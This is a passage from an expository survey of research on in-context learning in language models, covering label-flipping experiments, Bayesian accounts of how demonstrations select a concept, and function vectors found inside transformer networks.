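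Sensitivity also fell when the prompt described the task in more detail. This makes sense if a model combines information from the description and the pairs. The hotel prompt has only the words "Message" and "Label", so the model has to infer more from the pairs than it would if an instruction explained what the front desk means by "urgent".

### Flipped labels and meaningless labels

Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a model may be right to ignore them. Flipped labels are a better test because they contain a rule that conflicts with what the words normally mean. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) flipped the labels in 16 demonstrations per class but scored the answers against the original labels. Under this scoring, a model with 80% accuracy would stay at 80% if it ignored the flip and fall to 20% if it followed the flip perfectly.

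OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy with normal labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model reversed most of them. The largest versions of Google's PaLM also fell well below chance, to as low as 31%. Smaller models mostly stayed at or above chance, as did every size of GPT-3. Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override the usual meaning of a label.

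"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so models could learn what the labels meant only from the input-label pairs. Accuracy fell a lot in small models but very little in large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did no better than guessing with 8 billion or 62 billion parameters, but did well above chance with 540 billion. Large models also gained more from extra demonstrations.

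Instruction tuning seems to have made it easier for the models to learn a new name for a category, but harder to accept an old name with the opposite meaning. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-weight PaLM beat the ordinary one by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar". But when every label was flipped, none of the instruction-tuned versions fell clearly below chance. Most people now use instruction-tuned models, so this is relevant to anyone whose labels have a private meaning. For example, a hotel that uses "urgent" for messages that can wait would do better to choose another word.

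### Labels that models use but do not fully obey

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, looked at probabilities as well as answers. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 when the labels are correct and 0.6 when they are random. Its answer, and therefore its accuracy, is the same in both cases, but the labels have changed the probability.

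The team tested models from the Llama and Falcon families on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the prompt. Random labels almost always lowered the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average drop on movie reviews was 0.51, which means that the typical probability of the correct label fell to about 60% of its earlier value. The average drop was 0.80 on news topics but only 0.04 on a paraphrase test.

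Kossen and colleagues give several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. Accuracy is a coarse measure, some tasks were probably too hard for the models, and only one model had more than 20 billion parameters, although random labels affect larger models more. The earlier experiments also mostly used 16 demonstrations, and random labels do more damage in longer prompts.

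To test whether a model could learn something it cannot have seen in pretraining, two of the researchers used their private messages to each other. The model saw some messages with the correct writer's name attached, then had to identify who wrote others. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations. The models may have known in general how people's writing differs, but they could not have known how these two people write. This is the clearest evidence against a strict version of premise 2, because a model could not have worked out who wrote each message from the labels, the format and the kind of text alone.

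The models followed the pairs only partly, however. With flipped labels, they predicted the flipped answer better than chance but remained less certain of it than of the normal one. This gap had stopped narrowing by the time the prompt was full. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference after enough demonstrations. When "A" and "B" replaced the usual labels, it didn't matter which letter stood for which class. The models learned these labels faster than flipped ones but more slowly than normal ones.

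Kossen and colleagues also changed the labelling rule halfway through a prompt. When the models had seen equally many examples of each rule, they favoured the later one. Someone who adds corrected demonstrations to an old prompt should therefore put them near the end or, preferably, delete the old ones.

Wei and colleagues write that small models do not change their predictions when they see flipped labels, but Kossen and colleagues reply that their own results don't support this. Much of the disagreement is about how large a change should count. A model's accuracy falls clearly below 50% only if it reverses most of its answers, but its probabilities can change long before that.

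### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave task recognition and task learning their names and a testable definition. Recognition draws on the inputs and the labels, but not on which label goes with which input. If a model relies on recognition alone, then

P(y | x, pairs) = P(y | x, all the inputs, all the labels),

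so that reshuffling the labels among the inputs changes nothing. If the model has learned the mapping from the pairs, reshuffling should change its answers.

To separate the two, Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets:

- **Correct labels in an ordinary prompt.** The model can use both recognition and learning.
- **Random labels in the same prompt.** The labels still identify the task, but the pairs contain no mapping to learn.
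- **Abstract labels, such as numbers or letters, in a prompt that doesn't describe the task.** The pairs are consistent, but the labels have no useful meaning. The team assigned the symbols afresh for each prompt, because even "0" turned out to suggest "negative" to the models.

The tests covered GPT-3, Llama and Meta's OPT, in sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same across model sizes and numbers of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points better than guessing after eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models did poorly and extra demonstrations didn't help them. Large models improved steadily, and with 32 demonstrations the largest ones scored well above their random-label results. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to match their own scores with correct, meaningful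 labels. Progress was slower on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

These results explain much of the earlier disagreement. Min and colleagues mostly tested models of 13 billion weights or fewer with 16 demonstrations. In those conditions, most of the accuracy comes from recognition, so random labels reduce it only slightly. As models and prompts grow, learning adds to accuracy while recognition stays flat, so random labels reduce accuracy more.

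Random labels may not isolate recognition in large models, though. Kossen and colleagues point out that a capable model could detect that the labels are random and imitate them, which would lower its score even if it had recognised the task perfectly. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that abstract labels may not isolate learning either, because a model that succeeds with them may be matching the pattern to a concept from pretraining, which would be an advanced kind of recognition. A model that learns to label bad reviews "0" and good ones "1" was already able to tell them apart, and had to learn only which number went with which kind.

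Other work treats the two abilities as distinct. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that they compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced them to different parts of the network.

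Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends partly on the definition. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that it meets the mathematical definition but that experiments are needed to characterise it fully. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude that models do more than recall their training data but do not run an independent symbolic algorithm. Premise 2 depends only on whether the mapping in the prompt changes the answers.

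### How far premise 2 holds

How much input-label pairs contribute depends on what the model has to learn from them. If the hotel uses "urgent" and "routine" in their ordinary senses, the model needs to do little more than recognise the task. It has already learned what urgency is, and correct pairs mostly confirm it. Premise 2 is then roughly true, especially for small models and short prompts.

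If the hotel calls its categories "A" and "B", the model has to learn which letter stands for which kind of message. Large models can do this from a few dozen pairs, so the claim that models generalise more from conceptual structure than from examples is wrong for them. The claim is closer to the truth for small models, but only because they can't use the mapping, which lowers their accuracy.

The hotel might also want to sort messages by which of its two managers would prefer to answer them. A model could not have learned these two people's preferences in pretraining. It would have to learn how to sort the messages from the pairs, as the models did with the private messages, so the pairs would supply nearly all the information it needed. An explanation could also supply that information, but only if somebody at the hotel could put the managers' preferences into words.

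The random-label test is also weaker evidence for premise 2 than it appears. Correct labels can't improve a model's performance much when they match what it would have answered anyway, even if it takes full account of them. A small gain from correct labels is therefore compatible with the labels strongly controlling the model's answers, as experiments on more recent models show.

### Tests on newer models

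*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on demonstrations with correct and flipped labels. The table shows accuracy against the true labels for one of them, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | No demonstrations | Eight correct | Eight flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
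| Topic of news articles | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| Whether two questions are duplicates | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

On duplicate questions, flipped demonstrations raised accuracy by 31 points and correct ones by about 38, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the mapping, as premise 2 predicts. On film reviews, correct demonstrations added only two points, but flipped ones removed 43. The small gain there doesn't support the premise, because the pairs had a large influence and accuracy was already too high for correct ones to improve it much.

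Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn flipped labels, because none of their answers was both correct and consistent with the flipped demonstrations. No answer could be both, since a flipped label is always incorrect. The accuracies are more informative, because about half of the answers on film reviews matched the flipped labels. The demonstrations therefore cancelled the model's usual preference but did not reverse it. The prompts also opened with an instruction to classify the reviews normally, which the model had to disregard to follow the flipped pairs. Wei and colleagues used a plain template of inputs and outputs, which may have made flipped labels easier to follow.

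In other conditions, small models do learn flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) swapped labels such as "hate" and "non-hate" and counted an answer as right if it followed the swap. On tasks that depend on understanding a text in the prompt, all the models gained from the demonstrations, including some with fewer than 1.5 billion weights. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that demonstrations can help models that read both images and text override expectations formed in training, in sizes up to 235 billion weights. Its prompts balanced the labels where possible, so that a model couldn't gain just by noticing which answer was more common.

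The label space still has a strong effect. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, repeated the random-label experiment on six open models of up to 8 billion weights and again found that random labels did little harm. But when all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models identified descriptions of dogs correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. When Liu labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words, the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and the five words a combined probability of 42% to 67%.

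Liu takes this as a sign that models treat the labels in the demonstrations as a complete list of permitted answers. This may be reasonable, since "always answer cat" fits all eight demonstrations, and someone who labels everything with nonsense words presumably wants a nonsense word as the answer. The effect was also weaker in an instruction-tuned model that received the demonstrations in its normal chat format. Even so, if a hotel used a model to label messages and its examples all happened to be urgent, the model might label a question about breakfast "urgent".

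The newest of these experiments compares input-label pairs with definitions. Social scientists who classify texts write codebooks that define each category, such as the difference between a rally and a march. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put each definition beside the wrong label and gave the altered codebook to open models without any demonstrations. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions for about 11% of the texts and kept to the original labels for 56%. On sentences from party platforms, which had 49 possible labels, the figures were 3% and 30%. Most of its other answers matched neither.

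Changing the labels on the demonstrations had much more influence than changing the written definitions. When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the demonstrations without changing their texts, the models' answers shifted towards the new labels. The models also followed the swapped definitions much more often when the demonstrations agreed with them. Swapping definitions is an unusual test, and a model that does not call a march a rally when told to might still follow a slightly narrower definition of a march. But the experiment shows that input-label pairs can change how a model uses a word when a written definition alone does not.

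With the original codebook restored, demonstrations also helped a lot. Mishra and colleagues chose the ones most similar to the text being labelled, which raised Mistral's F1 score from 40 to 55 on party platforms and from 55 to 77 on reports of political violence. The codebook had already given the model the label space and the definitions, so neither can explain the gain. Randomly chosen demonstrations show the format equally well, yet they lowered the scores in every comparison. Much of the benefit came from the labels of the similar texts. A simple program that gave each text the most common label among its nearest neighbours, without using a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement on these two tasks.

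Input-label pairs sometimes made the codebook's definitions unnecessary. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 61 on party platforms with input-label pairs alone and 57 when the prompt also included the codebook. On political violence, it scored about 81 either way.

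## Examples as evidence for a concept the model already has

Input-label pairs can sometimes replace a written definition, perhaps because they act as evidence about which of the many concepts a model learned in pretraining is the intended one. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked this idea out mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first account of in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which means updating the probability of each possibility according to how well it explains the evidence.

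### A weighted average over concepts

Documents tend to keep to one subject and form. A Wikipedia biography, for example, usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to infer what kind of document it is processing, and Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a latent concept. A model can make the same inference from a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it can infer that these are statements of nationality and continue with "Polish".

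The probability of an answer is then an average over concepts:

p(y | S, x) = Σ p(y | S, x, θ) × p(θ | S, x), summed over every concept θ.

Here S stands for the demonstrations, x for the new input, y for a possible answer and θ for a concept. The term p(y | S, x, θ) is the probability of that answer if θ is the right concept. Its weight in the average, p(θ | S, x), is the probability that θ is the right concept given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

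p(θ | S, x) ∝ p(S, x | θ) × p(θ).

The prior, p(θ), is the probability of the concept before the prompt, and it depends on how common the concept was in the pretraining text. The likelihood, p(S, x | θ), is how probable the text of the prompt would be if θ had produced it. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the weights add up to 1.

A model that predicted its pretraining text perfectly would give the same probabilities as this calculation without being trained to do it, which is why Xie and colleagues call the inference implicit.

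### A worked example

Odds are easier to work with when there are only two concepts. The odds after the demonstrations equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the demonstrations are under one concept than under the other.

Suppose the hotel labels a message "A" if it is urgent, meaning that delay would do harm, and "B" otherwise. The model considers only one alternative, that "A" marks a complaint, and sorting messages by complaint is nine times as common in its pretraining text as sorting them by urgency. The prior odds are therefore 9 to 1 against the intended concept. Suppose also that labellers break their own rule a quarter of the time. "My father has collapsed in room 212" is urgent but not a complaint, so its label "A" has a probability of 3/4 if "A" means urgent and 1/4 if "A" means complaint. A demonstration like this is three times as likely under the intended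 concept as under the alternative.

| Demonstrations | Odds that "A" means urgent | Probability that "A" means urgent | Probability of "A" for the lift message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The last column applies the averaging formula to "Can somebody let us out of the lift?", which is urgent but not a complaint. After four demonstrations, the probability of "A" is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. The right label becomes the more probable one at the third demonstration.

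A pair changes the odds between two concepts only if its label is more likely under one than the other. A message about water coming through the ceiling is both urgent and a complaint, so the label "A" is equally likely under either concept. For the same reason, the four pairs in the original hotel prompt did not change the odds between urgency and the grammatical rule, and forty more like them would not have either.

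More demonstrations can overcome a low prior on the intended concept. If the odds started at one to a million and each demonstration tripled them, 13 demonstrations would make the intended concept the more probable one, since 3¹³ is about 1.6 million. But if the prior were exactly zero, no number of demonstrations would raise it. On this account, a model that learns flipped labels must have given the flipped meaning some small probability beforehand.

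A sentence that states the rule is also part of the prompt, so it multiplies the odds in the same way as a demonstration. If "A means that waiting would do harm" is 81 times likelier to appear when urgency is the right concept, it moves the odds in favour of urgency from 1:9 to 9:1, as much as four demonstrations do. Like demonstrations, it couldn't raise the probability of a concept with a prior of zero.

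### How many demonstrations a sentence is worth

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures the value of a task description as the number of extra demonstrations a model would need, without the description, to reach the same average error.

In a calculation for an ideal Bayesian predictor on a regression problem with five unknown numbers, a very precise task description was worth about 106 demonstrations. But if there was a one in ten chance that it described the wrong task, it was worth only 4.7 before the predictor saw any demonstrations, and making it more precise added almost nothing. After 100 demonstrations, its value rose to 83.5, because the demonstrations gave evidence of whether the description applied. A hotel that reuses old instructions would therefore benefit from including a few demonstrations, even if the instructions are detailed.

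Nguyen and colleagues then tested six language models on a simpler problem. Each prompt listed a few noisy numbers and asked for the next one, and the best answer was the unknown mean behind them. An added sentence gave a narrow range for that mean, which helped the ideal predictor as much as about 35 more numbers would. Without worked reasoning, the five models tested all gained less than a third of that benefit. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B gained all of it. When the prompt added that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong, the ideal benefit fell to the equivalent of 5.0 more numbers. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 again matched the ideal with reasoning, but without it they gained the equivalent of about 1.

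These results give mixed support to the theory of Xie and colleagues. Current models can weigh a description against examples almost perfectly, but mostly when they can write out the calculation, whereas the theory describes implicit inference. The problem is also unusual, since people rarely attach a margin of error to instructions.

### What the theory assumes

Xie and colleagues proved that the model approaches the highest possible accuracy as the number of demonstrations grows. Their proof treats pretraining text as the output of hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a word at each step. A concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. The proof also assumes that the language model matches the pretraining text exactly, that the intended concept is one of those that generated the text, and that the prompt is possible under that concept.

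Each join between demonstrations adds misleading evidence, because a sequence like "German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" is rare in ordinary text. The proof also requires every demonstration to provide more information about the concept than the joins obscure. Longer demonstrations make this easier, since they contain more words for each join. The inputs count as evidence along with the labels, which could explain why random labels did so little harm in the experiments of Min and colleagues. A post from Stanford AI Lab cites those experiments as support for the Bayesian account.

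To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, when it contained every possible transition between tokens but no concepts, and when the prompts came from five new concepts. The theory predicts the last failure because the new concepts have a prior of zero.

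Other results from the same experiments are harder to explain. An LSTM, an older type of network, predicted held-out text slightly worse than a 12-layer transformer, the type used in today's language models. Yet it answered 96% of the test prompts correctly, compared with 81% for the transformer. A theory that refers only to the training text can't explain that difference. Reordering the same four demonstrations also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, but the odds in the worked example come out the same in any order. In one version of the language, a few demonstrations were worse than none, probably because the joins were distracting.

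Large pretrained models depart from the worked example in another way: later demonstrations count for less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 demonstrations in which the answers matched a certain personality, such as a narcissist's. They modelled the odds that the model would answer in the same way as

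log odds = b + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of demonstrations, b is the logarithm of the prior odds, and γ and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. If α were 0, each demonstration would multiply the odds by the same factor, as in the hotel example. With α at 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, the hotel would need four demonstrations instead of two to reach even odds, and 16 instead of four to reach 9 to 1.

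With a term added for the changes Bigelow and colleagues made to the model's internal activations, the formula predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98. A similar curve described how the model learned scrambled sentiment labels. This is good evidence that the odds rise roughly in line with the theory, but weaker evidence that the network computes them, because the team fitted the constants to the model's average behaviour.

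There is also evidence against a strictly Bayesian reading. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes work showing that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data doesn't matter. For example, if a model gives "A" a probability of 60%, its forecasts after each possible next demonstration should still average 60% when weighted by the probability it assigns to that demonstration. A model that fails this test is not updating consistently, even if its accuracy improves with every demonstration.

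### Tasks that are new as wholes

A fixed list of concepts makes it hard to explain how models do tasks that probably never appeared in their training text. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, replace the list with a set of operations that writers combine. One operation might name a country's capital, and another might repeat a step for each item in a list. Together they produce a list of countries with their capitals, which looks like a prompt full of demonstrations.

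They measure a task's complexity by its description length D, the number of nodes in the tree of operations that generates it. The probability of a tree is at least e^(−ρD), where ρ is a positive constant. Every task that the operations can express therefore has a prior above zero, even if no document contained it. Complex tasks may start with much lower odds. For example, if three extra operations made a task a thousand times less probable, it would take seven demonstrations like those in the hotel example to make up the difference.

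Hahn and Goyal prove that the total number of errors over prompts with up to n examples is at most proportional to

Rₙ + D,

where Rₙ is the extra complexity of repeating an operation n times instead of using it once. If Rₙ grows more slowly than n, the error rate falls towards zero. The inference is still Bayesian in spirit, since the model favours the simplest process that explains the prompt, but the possible tasks no longer form a fixed list.

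The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the predictor is ideal, with unlimited data and capacity, and that the text follows a grammar that can repeat one operation on different objects. Its constants are unspecified, so it can't predict how many demonstrations a real prompt needs. It also covers only tasks that the grammar can express, so a model may still fail at a task that needs an operation absent from the training text.

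Hahn and Goyal trained transformers with up to 85 million weights on artificial documents about 30 objects and 10 functions that each link one object to another. Models trained on documents that combined operations freely scored above chance on every group of tasks, and almost perfectly on the simple ones. Models trained on text from five hidden Markov models, a design close to that of Xie and colleagues, could not do the tasks.

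Two of the functions never appeared in the same training document. When a task needed both, accuracy usually fell only slightly, so the models could recombine operations they had learned separately. But when they had to apply one of these functions to the result of the other, even the largest model succeeded only if it first wrote down the intermediate object.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 behaved similarly with strings of ten letters that it had almost certainly never seen. The tasks combined operations such as reversing a string or swapping its first and last letters. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, and it rose after fewer demonstrations on tasks with fewer parts, in line with the theorem. The operations themselves were probably familiar, so the experiment tests whether the model can recombine them, not whether it can learn an operation from nothing.

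Chiang and Yogatama (2026), in *Pelican Soup Framework*, need neither hidden Markov models nor a grammar. They assume that a paragraph doesn't contradict itself and that words can take on temporary meanings, as "she" refers to different people in different documents. Learning a task then means working out what each label stands for. Under some further conditions, the average log probability of the correct labels over T demonstrations is at least

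(1/T) × log P(z*),

where z* is the correct pairing of labels with meanings and P(z*) is its prior probability. The total loss over all the demonstrations is therefore at most −log P(z*). If the pairing has a prior of one in ten, that limit is 2.3, and for one in a thousand it is 6.9. Using "positive" for bad reviews should slow a model down, but a pairing that is 100 times rarer only triples the limit.

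Chiang and Yogatama reasoned that even a small model should perform well with pronouns as labels, because pronouns change their meaning all the time. With "he" and "she" as the labels for film reviews, GPT-2 Large was right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for "foo" and "bar". The pronoun prompts were also worded differently, which may account for part of the gap. The theory describes a perfect model that never contradicts itself, but real models sometimes do, for example when they reject their own examples of a concept.

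### Demonstrations that share a concept with the question

If demonstrations are evidence for a concept, they should help most when they share the concept the new question requires. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) found that demonstrations as complex as the test problem helped slightly more than simpler ones, and describes this as consistent with Bayesian inference. But most theories of learning would predict the same result.

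Štefánik and Kadlčík (2022), in *Can In-context Learners Learn a Reasoning Concept from Demonstrations?*, tested the idea more directly. They used four datasets in which people had explained the answers or labelled the reasoning behind them:

- **OpenBookQA**, elementary science questions. The shared concept was a relation such as "generates", taken from explanations like "a stove generates heat".
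- **WorldTree**, science exam questions. The demonstrations shared as many supporting facts as possible with the new question, and the prompt also listed the demonstrations' facts.
- **HotpotQA**, questions that require information from several passages. The demonstrations involved the same relation to the same thing, such as being an American director.
- **GLUE Diagnostic**, pairs of sentences that test logical inference. The demonstrations shared a logical feature such as double negation.

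Each prompt had three demonstrations. For every test question, the team compared how models performed when the demonstrations shared the question's concept and when they were chosen at random, so differences in question difficulty could not affect the result. The models included GPT-3, InstructGPT and three families of instruction-tuned models called T0, Tk-Instruct and Flan.

Every concept significantly helped at least one model, but most models did not benefit consistently. Larger models did not benefit more. Tk-Instruct gained from shared logic but did worse with shared science facts. InstructGPT responded only to shared logic. The two T0 models improved in seven of eight cases, although their training covered only 35 tasks, compared with more than 1,600 for Tk-Instruct. Larger Flan models also seemed to gain, but mainly because they did badly with random demonstrations.

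These results don't clearly support or contradict the Bayesian account. If a model already favours the right concept by 99 to 1, three more demonstrations of the kind in the hotel example would raise that concept's probability only from 99% to 99.96%. No gain might therefore mean that the model couldn't use the concept or that it didn't need the demonstrations. A gain would be ambiguous too, because questions that share a relation or a fact probably share vocabulary and subject matter, which could explain the improvement. Two of the test sets were also small, with 182 and 282 questions. The experiment does show that these models did not reliably pick up a useful concept from three demonstrations of it.

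### Training models to use the shared concept

Most instruction tuning of the time used randomly chosen demonstrations, which did little to teach a model to look for a concept that they shared with the question. In *Concept-aware Data Construction Improves In-context Learning of Language Models*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and Sojka (2024) instead choose the demonstrations for each training question in two steps, a method they call concept-aware training. The first step keeps only demonstrations that need the same reasoning as the question. The second takes a random 20 of these and picks the ones that leave the model least likely to give the right answer. Without the second step, some demonstrations might be nearly identical to the question, and the model could copy their answers.

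The team fine-tuned models with about 1 billion and 3 billion weights on two question-answering datasets. The first was artificial and labelled each question with a chain of reasoning steps, such as "select, group, project". The second contained ordinary English questions without such labels, so the team used the first word, such as "who" or "where", as a rough substitute. The team trained the comparison models in the same way, but with random demonstrations.

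Models with and without concept-aware training both did better on 14 kinds of reasoning absent from their training when the demonstrations shared the question's reasoning. Concept-aware training made this gain about twice as large for the smaller model and four times as large for the larger one. It also led to significantly higher accuracy on 41 of 60 tasks from Natural-Instructions, a collection of varied language tasks, for one model size and on 45 for the other. Most of the remaining tasks showed no significant difference. These prompts used randomly chosen demonstrations, so the benefit didn't depend on selecting good ones.

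Some of the improvement may have little to do with concepts. In 7 of 20 tests on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks, the comparison models failed to follow the instruction and gave answers that were not among the allowed labels. On one task, the larger model scored 2 out of 100 after training with random demonstrations and 57 after concept-aware training, probably because it had learned which answers the task allowed. However, when Štefánik and colleagues used only the first step of the method, the models still showed most of the improvement on reasoning tasks, which suggests that sharing a concept mattered there.

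Concept-aware training also made the models less dependent on familiar labels. Replacing the labels with words such as "foo" and "bar" lowered their performance much less than that of T0, Tk-Instruct and Flan. With flipped labels, though, the smaller concept-trained model still relied on the labels' usual meanings about as much as the comparison models did. The method needs training questions with labelled reasoning, which are scarce outside artificial datasets, and the team tried it only on T5-family models. But training on just two datasets made models with a few billion weights better at learning from input-label pairs, so the weak use of pairs in earlier small models was due at least partly to their training.

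## What the network represents when it infers a task

When demonstrations that shared a question's concept failed to raise accuracy, Štefánik and Kadlčík could not tell whether the model had failed to detect the concept or did not need the demonstrations. Researchers can investigate further with open models by recording the numbers inside the network while it processes a prompt, changing some of them, and checking whether the answer changes.

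For each token, a transformer keeps a vector that it updates layer by layer. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens. If h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, aⱼ(ℓ) is what head j adds, and m(ℓ) comes from the part of the layer that processes each token separately, then

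h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + m(ℓ) + Σ aⱼ(ℓ), summed over the heads j.

The network predicts the next word from the final vector at the last token of the prompt. Information about the demonstrations can reach this vector only through attention heads, so they are the place to look for a representation of the task.

### Finding a function vector

In a rough first test in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J many prompts that demonstrated antonyms and averaged the vectors at the last token in layer 12. They then added this average to the residual stream while the model processed a new word without any demonstrations. GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 24.3% of the time, so the average must have contained some information about the task.

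To find out which heads supplied it, they used causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of an effect passes through one component. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on prompts that demonstrate the task correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the labels in the demonstrations, so that "hot" might be paired with "small". The right answer becomes less probable.
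3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1.
4. Measure how much the probability of the right answer y rises.

The rise is the head's causal indirect effect:

CIE(a) = P(y | shuffled prompt, with a replaced by its average) − P(y | shuffled prompt).

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.20 when the labels are shuffled, and restoring one attention head's normal output raises it to 0.35. That head's effect is 0.15. The rest of the network still processes the shuffled prompt, so the increase must come from the head's output. Shuffling keeps the format and the label space intact, so the method identifies heads that carry information beyond these.

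Only a few heads had a large effect. The team kept the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, and 100 of the 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used the same heads for every task, and summed the heads' average outputs on a task to get that task's function vector.

### Adding the vector and removing it

The researchers then added the vector about a third of the way through the network as it processed a prompt with no demonstrations. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, such as giving antonyms, capitals or plurals.

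| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled labels | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues tested only words that the model got right after ten correct demonstrations, so the figures measure how much of its few-shot performance the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word [test word], it usually means", GPT-J almost never continued with an antonym without the vector, but it did so 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector.

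To test whether a function vector is just a list of likely answers, the team converted the vectors directly into word probabilities. The vector for capitals gave high probabilities to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", so it contained the label space. The team then built substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 words. The substitute for capitals scored 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the real vector, but the substitute for antonyms scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. The demonstrations had therefore conveyed more than the label space, contrary to a strict reading of premise 2. However, GPT-J had already learned what antonyms were, so the pairs only had to identify which learned relation to apply.

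Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found much the same. They worried that the vector might depend on the question as well as the demonstrations, so they ended the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" with an irrelevant question, "Plum →", and copied the vector at the last arrow from a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the arrow's vector with the copy. Over 18 tasks, this kept about 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy, while the same prompts without the copied vector reached only 10–20%.

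In one test where the vector and the demonstrations conflicted, the prompt showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet, while the copied vector came from a task that turned letters into capitals. The model gave the capital 77% of the time, so in this set-up, at least, the vector mattered more than the demonstrations.

These experiments show that a function vector can start a task, but not that a model normally needs one. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether models need the heads that produce function vectors by disabling them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced each head's output with its average over many tasks, which removes information specific to the current task. For comparison, they did the same to induction heads, which many researchers had considered the main mechanism of in-context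 learning. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

Disabling the function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy far more than disabling the induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. The two kinds of head overlap slightly, so Yin and Steinhardt also disabled induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Copying seems to matter more in very small models, since disabling either kind of head had similar effects in the smallest one. Some function-vector heads began as induction heads early in training, but no head changed in the other direction.

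### How the demonstrations add up

An average over many prompts can't show how the demonstrations in a single prompt produce its function vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this idea in six models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one demonstration and the question, and recorded the resulting vector vᵢ. After doing this for each of the n demonstrations, they compared the vectors with the function vector v of the whole prompt:

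v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

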